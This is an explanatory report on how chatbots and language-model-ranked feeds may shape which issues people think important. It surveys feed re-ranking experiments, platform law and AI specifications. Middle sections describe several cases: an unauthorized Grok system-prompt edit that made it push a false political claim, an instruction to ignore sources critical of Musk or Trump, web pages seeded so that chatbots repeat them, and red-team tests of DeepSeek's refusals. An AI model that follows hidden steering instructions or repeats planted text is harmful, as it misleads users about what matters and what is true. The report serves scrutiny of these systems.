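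Researchers also know too little about what people type into chatbots. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2026), a German media regulator, notes that earlier research on the variety of information in chatbots used almost only idealized prompts. Its own study examines whether people type keywords or full questions, and how often their wording triggers a web search.

### Do users come to care about different issues?

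Resendez and colleagues (2025), in *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, asked users which issues they thought important. In October 2021, they surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands every day for a week. Of these, 112 got their news mainly from Google Assistant, 126 from Facebook and 114 from the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Google Assistant was an older technology, a voice assistant rather than a chatbot built on a modern language model.

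Each day, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers checked whether each answer was among that day's five most common, either across the whole sample or among users of the same channel. They expected NOS website users to agree most, Facebook users to agree least, and Google Assistant users to fall in between.

Google Assistant users agreed least about what was important. Their answers were less likely to match the common ones in six of eight comparisons, which covered both broad issues and specific events. Facebook and NOS users did not differ significantly, although Facebook personalizes its feed and NOS sets one agenda for everyone. The researchers also predicted that trust in a channel would strengthen its influence on users' priorities, but found no support for this.

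The result fits the idea that assistants give people separate agendas, but it is weak evidence that assistants cause the separation. Resendez and colleagues grouped people by the channel they already used, and people who choose to get news from a voice assistant may already have had unusual priorities. They may also have used other sources. The survey measured how far people agreed with one another but did not compare their answers with what Google Assistant had told them, so a group whose members agreed less might have been following the assistant closely or ignoring it.

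The UK AI Security Institute found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for answers around the 2024 election. People who used them to look up political issues gained about as much knowledge as people who used ordinary search engines. This research also leaves open whether chatbots affect which issues people think important, because two voters can know equally much about immigration and still disagree about whether it is the country's biggest problem.

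Chatbots may influence which issues people think important, because in the experiments with headlines, people seemed to treat the selection of stories as a sign of what mattered. A chatbot can make that sign explicit by beginning its answer with "The main issues this week are". Chatbot users are also fairly receptive. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of them trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. But trusting a chatbot's facts is different from trusting its choice of issues, and people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

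An experiment like the one with edited newscasts in New Haven could test this. Researchers would randomly assign people to get their news from a chatbot or a news site for a few weeks, save every chatbot answer, and ask the most-important-problem question before and after. Participants would need to word their own requests, because a chatbot may raise different issues with a nurse who mentions her job than with one who doesn't.

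## What happens when a feed is re-ranked by stated values or a user's own instructions?

Researchers have run randomized experiments that re-rank the posts in people's social media feeds. In some, the researchers wrote the ranking criterion, and in others the users did. The experiments provide good evidence that re-ranking by a written criterion can change how people feel about the other political party, but much less evidence about which issues gain or lose space in the feed.

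### Taking over a feed

Researchers can re-rank a feed without the platform's help. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts each batch of posts the platform sends and forwards it to the researchers' server. A language model scores the posts against a written criterion, the server reorders them, and the extension displays the result as if it had come from the platform. A control group installs the same extension but sees the original order. The researchers then compare the two groups' survey answers.

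In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) re-ranked participants' feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the steps. X sent about 35 posts at a time to the "For you" feed. A small classifier picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, or distrust of people in general. A post counted as hostile if at least four answers were yes. This process delayed the feed by about three seconds when a participant first opened it.

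### Warmer feelings toward the other party

The 1,256 people who completed the study were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues. Everyone saw their normal feed for three days, and then the researchers altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment (727 people), they moved hostile posts far down. In the other (529 people), they inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants from the same party. The table compares each treatment group with its control group and gives 95% intervals for feelings toward the other party.

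| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the study (0 to 100) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

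Piccardi and colleagues equate the change of about two points with three years of rising hostility between American parties. The change may not last, because they asked the final questions only a day after the experiment ended, and by then the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant. But participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

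The preprint reported no significant change in time spent on X or in the rate of likes. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. A company that earns money from attention might therefore hesitate to adopt such a ranking.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* did not measure which issues people thought important. Its data files cover feelings toward the parties, emotions, and attitudes such as support for political violence, but include no question about the country's problems.

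### How a rule about tone changes the topics

Re-ranking a feed by a criterion that names no issue can still change which issues a user sees. Suppose that in a resident's feed, hostility is common in posts about immigration but rare in posts about schools. If the operator tells a language model to move hostile posts down, and she stops scrolling before she reaches them, she will see fewer posts about immigration.

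| | Posts before | Hostile posts | Posts she can still reach | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 20 | 12 | 8 | 20% | 9% |
| Schools | 20 | 2 | 18 | 20% | 21% |
| Everything else | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60% | 70% |

Immigration loses more than half its share, although the instruction doesn't mention it. If every position counts equally, the general rule is

new share = old share × (1 − hostile fraction of the issue's posts) ÷ (1 − hostile fraction of all posts)

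An issue loses exposure whenever its posts are hostile more often than the average post in the feed.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the experiment on X. Before the researchers changed anything, 32% of the posts participants saw were political, and about a third of those were hostile. Removing 91% of the hostile posts would have cut the political share of the feed to about 25%. The researchers recorded the share of political posts each day, so others can check this estimate. But the released files contain no topics or post texts, so no one can use them to tell whether posts about immigration lost more space in the feed than posts about schools.

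The wording of the questions could also have affected some issues more than others. One question asked about biased evaluation of political facts, and its definition included posts that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance". GPT-3.5 could therefore answer yes for a calm post arguing for stricter border controls. One yes was not enough to move a post down, but this question was among the three that most often got a yes, and yes answers to several of the eight questions tended to occur together.

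Republicans would also have lost a slightly larger share of their political content under the rule than Democrats, because hostile posts made up 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% in Democrats' feeds.

The original feed wasn't neutral, so a loss of exposure is not necessarily a distortion. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an audit of Twitter in which engagement ranking amplified anger more than any other emotion in political tweets. If immigration had reached 20% of the resident's feed because angry posts rank well, burying those posts might bring its share closer to what the accounts she follows write about. An operator has to decide what immigration's share should be before judging whether 9% is too low.

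### Replacing posts instead of burying them

An operator could avoid part of this side effect by replacing a hostile post with a calmer one about the same issue. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankers in an experiment with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Two rankers replaced political posts, though not necessarily with posts about the same issue. Two others changed the order of posts, and one added news.

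| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
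| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on matching topics from 95 outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The sample was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another. Participants used Facebook and Reddit slightly less but X slightly more, by about 20 seconds a day. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker, because they could not change feeds on phones and writers might adapt to the new ranking.

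Diverse Approval replaced posts about public issues with other posts about public issues, so the total amount of public affairs content should have stayed roughly steady, but the mix of issues could have changed. A story about flood relief may appeal to supporters of both parties, while one about abortion may not, even if it is politely written. A ranker that requires approval from both sides could therefore favor issues on which they already agree.

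None of the outcomes that Stray and colleagues name is about which issues people think important. But they saved all 196 million items that participants saw in algorithmic feeds, and sorting the posts by issue would show whether any of the five rankers had moved immigration or schools up or down in the feeds. The team had not yet analyzed the text of the posts when it announced the results in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

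Adding news did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news. It could still have affected which issues the public thought important, since headlines alone did so in Bryanov's experiment.

### Ranking by what users value

In those experiments the researchers chose one criterion for everyone in a group. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, instead let each person's values determine the order. They used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues in their audit of X. GPT-4o rates how strongly a post supports each value, from 0 to 6. Users weight each value from −1 to 1, either directly or by answering a questionnaire about their values. The system multiplies each rating by that value's weight, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

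Suppose GPT-4o gives a post about a burglary 5 for societal security, a post about a polluted river 6 for nature and 2 for societal security, and a post about school funding 5 for equality. A resident weights societal security at 1, equality at 0.5 and everything else at 0. The burglary post ranks first with 5 points, followed by school funding with 2.5 and the river with 2. If she changes nature to 1 and societal security to 0, the river post ranks first with 6 points and the burglary post drops to last with 0. Changing the weights on her values has moved pollution above crime in her feed, although she didn't mention either issue.

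Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against the average ratings of several people. GPT-4o differed from those averages by a mean of 0.95 points, and individual human raters differed by 1.07.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognize the new order. They showed 141 X users pairs of unlabeled 20-post feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly. People picked the right feed 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did best with concrete values such as caring (90%) and no better than chance with not upsetting others (47%). In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 73% of the time, compared with about 62% for those who moved several. A user who adjusts many values may therefore struggle to tell whether the feed matches her settings.

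For 47 participants who could use all 19 sliders, the new order of posts was almost unrelated to X's (a correlation of 0.06). Posts about caring, equality and nature gained the most, followed closely by posts about independence and novelty. Posts about security, tradition, success and wealth gained much less. Epstein and colleagues found that X's own algorithm had tended to promote tradition and security and demote caring and nature. Feeds ranked by users' values might therefore contain more about the environment, and less about crime, than X's default. This is a guess, because the analysis covered values rather than issues.

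The researchers could test that guess with a calculation they already use. They measured how strongly a feed expressed a value by adding up its ratings for that value, giving more weight to higher positions, much as exposure share does for issues. Replacing the value ratings with issue labels would show how exposure to crime and pollution changed.

All four broad groups of values gained on average, because the system moved up posts that expressed values of any kind. This could push plain announcements down the feed. "The council votes on the fire station at seven on Tuesday" may score 0 on every value, which would rank it below any post that supports a value the resident likes. The sliders also can't add an announcement that X never selected for the "For you" feed.

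For *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of 78 values from research on social media, including well-being and productive discourse, and built a classifier for each with a language model. Users can install the classifiers one at a time or in combination, and the system re-ranks their feeds as they browse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that the library doesn't represent which values conflict, although every ranking has to favor some values over others. A user who gives well-being a high weight could also lose most posts about an issue such as a war, because few of them will score well on well-being.

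### Describing a feed in words

A user can also describe the feed she wants, as people do with Attie. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* argues that people find this hard because they don't foresee the choices involved. Someone who asks for "important news" may not have considered whether a council vote counts, so the model has to decide.

In the study, 400 participants first wrote a description of the Bluesky feed they wanted. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, the topics that belonged in it, and the kinds of posts that would serve or hinder that purpose. The others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions without an interviewer. A language model then used the descriptions to filter and rank real posts.

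Of the people who were interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first, and 23% had no preference. Among those who revised without an interviewer, preferences split almost evenly. The interview also increased the number of wanted posts and reduced the number of unwanted ones.

These results measure satisfaction and don't show which issues gained space. An interview makes the choice of issues more deliberate than a value slider does, because it includes direct questions about topics. But the model conducting the interview also suggests directions and gives examples. If it asks the resident whether she would like posts about crime, housing or elections, she may choose from those three and never think of the fire service. The model's choice of examples would then have influenced the feed before it ranked any posts.

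Bonsai, another research system that builds Bluesky feeds from a description, divides the work into planning the feed, finding sources, filtering posts and ranking them. The choice of sources may affect the public agenda as much as the ranking does. A feed that draws only on national newspapers will probably leave out news about the fire station, whatever the ranking instruction.

### How far should users decide?

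Written instructions let people choose the tone of posts separately from the topic. If a feed offers only topic settings, a user who is tired of furious posts about immigration might turn off the whole topic. With a language model, she can ask for calm posts about immigration instead. She can also keep seeing posts about issues that matter to her, even if those posts get few likes.

Most people may never give such an instruction. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's default feed, though some may have preferred it. Bluesky users have built tens of thousands of custom feeds, and some of these have tens of thousands of users, so one person's description can set the mix of issues for many readers who never wrote one. Too many controls can also put people off. Some participants who could move all 19 value sliders found the number of options overwhelming.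 If most users leave the settings alone, the operator's default will affect the public agenda far more than the controls do.

People's instructions may also hide something important. If the resident asks for no politics, the model may leave out news about the fire station, and she won't learn of the closure until it happens. There is still a good case for respecting her request, because it is her attention and political posts can make people feel worse. Participants in the experiment on X felt less angry while they saw fewer hostile posts, and those who received extra news in Stray and colleagues' study reported slightly worse experiences on social media.

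The argument against letting people filter out politics is that some of the harm falls on others. One resident who avoids politics makes little difference to a council vote on closing a fire station. But if half the city does the same, the council may face no organized opposition, and the residents who did follow the news lose the station too. An operator could reserve a small part of every feed for public affairs, as Add News did with up to 15%. Residents who had asked for no politics would then still see some, and the operator would have to decide which issues to show them.

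## Who can steer these systems, and what does the law require of them?

The company that runs a feed chooses its instructions and weights, but others can also change which issues become prominent. Owners have demanded special treatment, employees have edited prompts, governments have forbidden certain subjects, and outsiders have published text that models pick up. Showing that the emphasis changed is usually easier than showing that anyone intended it.

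### The owner's account

In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Joe Biden. The report relied on people inside the company. Musk did not confirm it, though he posted that the company was adjusting the "algorithm".

Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, *Fortune* magazine created 12 X accounts with interests such as fashion, sports and travel (Hays, 2024, *Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds*). None of the accounts followed Musk, and the magazine scrolled through 60 to 100 posts a day on each one for five days. By the second day, a post by Musk had appeared in all 12 feeds. In two thirds of the sessions, one of his posts was among the first three. Political posts made up between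 19% and 83% of the accounts' feeds, although ten of the accounts had not engaged with any.

The test is good evidence that X showed Musk's posts to people who had not asked for them, but weaker evidence that X boosted the posts on purpose. Musk had about 203 million followers, more than anyone else on X, and could post 20 or more times a day. A ranker that has little data on a new user may fall back on popular posts, and in the last week of October many of those were about the election. Two former employees told Hays that this could not explain so much content from one person, and one thought a "manual override" was almost certain. *Fortune* did not name either of them and had no access to the code.

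Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found in a 2024 working paper that views of Musk's posts rose by about 138% from around July 13, 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Views rose less for the other accounts they examined. A change to the algorithm could have caused the larger rise, but so could the endorsement, which came on the day a gunman shot at Trump.

The case for a deliberate boost is therefore stronger for 2023 than for 2024. An owner with extra reach can influence the public agenda just by choosing what to post about. One post in *Fortune*'s test falsely claimed that Democrats had "imported" illegal immigrants to swing states.

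### A sentence in Grok's prompt

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things, including a baseball player's salary. The claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide is false, but even an accurate reply about farm murders would have drawn users' attention to an issue they had not asked about.

xAI explained the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions that the company adds to every conversation. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called it unauthorized and a violation of its policies, and promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review of every change and monitor the replies around the clock.

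By xAI's own account, the edit was deliberate, but the company did not name the person who made it, so it is less clear who did it and why. Some people suspected that Musk was involved because he had often posted about the treatment of white South Africans, but nobody has produced evidence that he ordered the change. Three months earlier, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said the employee had done this without approval.

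In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI blamed an update that restored old instructions for about 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended this result, even though someone had written the instructions deliberately. An instruction to reflect the tone and context of posts would also tend to make a model repeat whatever issues its angriest users bring up.

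People noticed the May edit within hours because it was so clumsy. A subtler instruction, such as "When several stories are equally relevant, prefer the one about violent crime," would not have produced bizarre replies about baseball and might have stayed in the prompt for months.

### Subjects a government puts off limits

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that threatens state power or national unity. It is hard to know how much of a model's behavior comes from these rules and how much comes from the company's caution or from training text that censors had already filtered.

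In January 2025, Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. For about 85% of them, the model either refused to answer or gave a stock answer in line with the government's position. Promptfoo wrote the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure would be much lower for ordinary questions about China.

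A user can see when a model refuses to discuss a subject, but if the same model ranks forty news stories and puts one about a protest in Xinjiang last, a reader who sees only the top stories won't know it was there. None of these tests measured whether models that avoid a subject in conversation also rank it lower, but an operator should check before using such a model to choose news.

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and run it, so a developer in another country could build these restrictions into an app without meaning to. Developers can also try to remove them, as the search company Perplexity did by training the model further on questions about some 300 censored topics. It released that version in February 2025.

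Governments can also steer these systems through what they buy. In July 2025, Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order does not ban any subject, but it gives companies that want federal contracts a reason to consider what officials will regard as neutral.

### Text written for models to find

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his website that named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features were repeating the claim. He succeeded with one page because nobody else had written about the subject.

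Researchers suspect that a group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network is trying something similar on a much larger scale. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, the nonprofit made the reasonable but unproven inference that they might be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models.

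The evidence that the Pravda network can steer chatbots' answers is mixed. In March 2025, the rating company NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated them. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable sources have written little on a question. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and worded some prompts to invite a false answer, which probably explains much of the difference.

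Both tests began with a question about a particular claim, so they show little about which issues chatbots raise when the user doesn't name one. Flooding the web with articles about one subject, even accurate ones, could still make that subject more prominent in answers to "What's in the news this week?" if the articles take up enough of the search results.

### Why a change of emphasis is hard to see

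A feed can double its coverage of crime without including any false statements, so fact-checkers may not catch the change. Users can't easily notice it either, because each sees only their own feed.

Suppose an operator quietly raises the share of posts about crime from 20% to 25%. A resident who reads forty posts a day would then see ten about crime instead of eight, on average. But chance often moves the daily count by two or three, so she has no way of telling that the operator changed anything.

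A researcher would need about 1,100 posts from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual significance test. Twenty-eight residents could supply them if each recorded forty posts in each period. In practice the researcher would need more posts, because those in one person's feed tend to resemble each other.

Even a clear increase would not show that the operator had done anything, because there might have been more crime that week. The researcher would need a comparison from the same days, such as the residents' chronological feeds. This comparison can reveal a change in the ranking, but to learn whether anyone intended it, investigators need prompts, records of who edited them, or witnesses.

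### Preferences inside a trained model

In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (January 2026), Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued that X's newly published code was less transparent than it looked. He pointed out that older versions openly revealed special attention to Musk's posts and to Republicans and Democrats, while in the new version any such preference would be part of a trained model. In his view, Musk no longer has to tell programmers to favor the right, because a model that has learned that anger keeps people on the platform will do it anyway.

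His general point is sound, but the old code was weaker evidence than he implies. It contained labels for Musk, Democrats and Republicans, which Twitter's engineers said they used only to monitor statistics, and the company soon deleted them. Wiedemann's account of why the new model would favor right-wing posts is plausible and fits the finding by Gauthier and colleagues that X's earlier algorithm promoted conservative posts, but it is a prediction, and he offers no measurements of the new model.

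X has responded by publishing more. In July 2026, Musk promised to release all of the company's code and offered to let outsiders verify that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would be useful because it could expose a secret multiplier for the owner's posts, but it could not reveal a preference that the ranking model has learned.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

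The European Union's Digital Services Act sets rules for online services, with stricter ones for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table lists the duties most relevant to salience. It draws on the legal text published by the Council of the European Union and on Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, which reproduces Article 27.

| Duty | Who has to comply | What it could reveal about issues |
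|---|---|---|
| State the main criteria for ranking (Article 27) | Online platforms | The criteria in general terms |
| Assess and reduce risks to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large platforms and search engines | Whatever the company examines |
| Offer an option without profiling (Article 38) | Very large platforms and search engines | How the personalized version differs |
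| Give data to regulators and researchers (Article 40) | Very large platforms and search engines | Each issue's exposure share, if researchers get the right data |

Article 27 requires a platform to explain in plain language why it suggests certain content and why some criteria count for more than others. According to the law firm Freshfields, the platform does not have to list every criterion or publish the weights. It could therefore comply by saying that it predicts what users will engage with, without mentioning that this favors stories about crime over stories about schools. If a language model ranked the feed, its written instruction would presumably count as a main criterion, but the platform might only have to summarize it.

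Articles 34 and 35 come closest to covering effects on the public agenda. Companies must assess their risks at least once a year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks, and may have to test and change those systems. But the articles do not define harm to civic discourse or mention the mix of issues people see. A lawyer could argue that a feed harms civic discourse if it buries all local politics, but this would be much harder to argue if the feed only shows a little too much crime news.

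Companies also carry out these assessments themselves. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the law's record in recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland "sobering".

Prighter's *Recommender systems* describes the option without profiling, a feed that does not use personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed can meet this requirement. But in the experiment on X, turning the algorithm off did not reverse its effect on users' priorities, so the right to opt out may protect new users better than people who have used the ranked feed for years.

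Of these duties, data access is the most promising for measuring salience. According to Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny*, regulators can require a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Researchers at universities and similar institutions can apply for internal data if they are independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to supply suitable data. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the platform.

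### The cases against X

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, including those on access for researchers. The Commission has since accepted X's plan to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X has to give eligible researchers free access to public data, and its terms can no longer prohibit them from collecting it automatically. A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. X has until about January 2027 to make the changes.

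On January 26, 2026, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X, open since December 2023, to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extension includes X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, IT-Online reports. The same day, the Commission opened a new case on Grok's other functions on X, after users had made Grok produce sexualized images of real people, including children.

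The new case was still undecided in early December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have reached a finding on the recommender either. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. If companies can leave a chatbot out of their risk reports, they will also leave out which issues it brings up.

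In a separate case, the Commission preliminarily found in November 2026 that the design of TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the Act by showing people more and more of what they have interacted with, including videos about sadness or body image (the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The same mechanism could fill a resident's feed with posts about burglaries. But the finding concerns harm to users' mental health, which is easier to demonstrate than harm to the public's sense of which issues matter.

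### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act covers at least part of ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, describing it as a "hybrid service" that can answer users' questions in several ways, including by searching the web (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The additional duties that come with this designation apply by January 2027.

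ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think it is unsettled whether the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act (DSA) cover those conversations. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because it is related to search, and that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. They also report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data access rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites. Researchers will be able to make similar data requests about ChatGPT.

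ChatGPT's legal category could affect what OpenAI must disclose. Freshfields notes that the duty to state the main ranking criteria does not apply to search engines, so OpenAI may not have to publish even a general description of how ChatGPT chooses what to mention. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform. If regulators agreed, the duty could apply.

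### Curation as speech in the United States

American law starts from the opposite concern, that a government might control what private companies publish. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, largely because legislators believed the platforms were silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts because those courts had not examined everything the laws might apply to.

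All nine justices agreed with that outcome. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote, for a majority of them, that much like a newspaper editor, a company such as Facebook engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. A state cannot override those choices merely to achieve the balance of views it prefers. The same reasoning would make it difficult for a state to dictate how much crime or education news a feed carries.

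The majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. A feed ranked purely by engagement might fit that description. X's feed probably does not, because the company also applies rules about things like spam and repeated authors.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but questioned whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners ask a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides what is hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, also doubted that an algorithm's decisions are expressive when even its developers can't explain them.

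If an operator tells a language model, "Give more space to immigration," a person has set an editorial policy that the First Amendment probably protects. If the instruction is only "Put important posts first" and the model favors immigration because of its training, Barrett's question applies. Deliberate steering may therefore have stronger legal protection than accidental bias, even though many users would object more to the steering.

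Courts have begun to address questions the law leaves open, such as whether feeds and chatbot output count as speech, but not consistently. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed most of a California law restricting personalized feeds for minors to stand for the time being, partly because whether such feeds are expressive depends on how each one works. In May 2025, in a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

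Treating a company's recommendations as its own protected speech can also expose it to liability. In August 2024, another appeals court held that if TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, the law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts does not cover those recommendations. Six months later, a different appeals court reached the opposite result in a case about Facebook's algorithm.

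Disclosure laws face constitutional limits too. In September 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports would force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law modeled on Article 27 would instead require platforms to disclose their ranking criteria. Those disclosures would be more factual, but a company could still argue that describing what its feed treats as important means taking a position.

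## What should a curating model be told about which issues to make prominent?

The law leaves most decisions about emphasis to companies, so a lot depends on what they tell their models. A model's developer writes a **specification**, a document setting out how the model should behave in every product. An app's operator then adds its own instruction. Where that instruction doesn't cover something, the model relies on what it learned in training, which the developer tries to make consistent with the specification.

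### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI published a new version of its specification, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred its models from steering users by selectively emphasizing or leaving out viewpoints, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. This is the rule closest to agenda-setting, and it probably survives in some form, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

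An answer about prison sentences that left out the case for shorter ones would break this rule, but a feed with five crime stories and nothing about the fire station might not, because it leaves out an issue rather than a viewpoint on one. The rule is also about pursuing an agenda, and a model that puts crime first because newspapers in its training text did so isn't pursuing one in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could extend the rule to cover issues as well as viewpoints, but would then have to define how much emphasis on an issue is too much.

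OpenAI also promises more for ChatGPT than for other companies' apps. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, it encouraged but did not require developers who build on its models to follow its principles for ChatGPT. A news app that ranks stories with an OpenAI model may therefore have more freedom than ChatGPT does.

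Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, and the tests covered only text conversations. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A ranker faces hard cases routinely. An example that puts a flood warning above a celebrity's birthday wouldn't help it decide whether the school budget should rank above a burglary, which people disagree about.

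### Anthropic and Microsoft

In January 2026, Anthropic rewrote its specification for Claude, which it calls a constitution, to teach the model how to think as well as what to do (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). In the new version, Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed, which by default means giving balanced information on contested questions, preferring neutral words to loaded ones, and keeping its opinions on divisive political subjects to itself unless asked.

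These rules apply once a subject has come up. Ranking posts doesn't require Claude to state an opinion or choose neutral words. Anthropic's reasons for Claude to be careful about its influence are more relevant to ranking. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes add up. Both reasons apply to a model that ranks a million feeds, but they don't tell it which story to put first.

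The legal scholar Yuval Shany has asked how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic might affect its answers to researchers who examine the company critically, or to users comparing it with competitors (University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). A news app would face a similar question if it used Claude to rank a story about a lawsuit against Anthropic.

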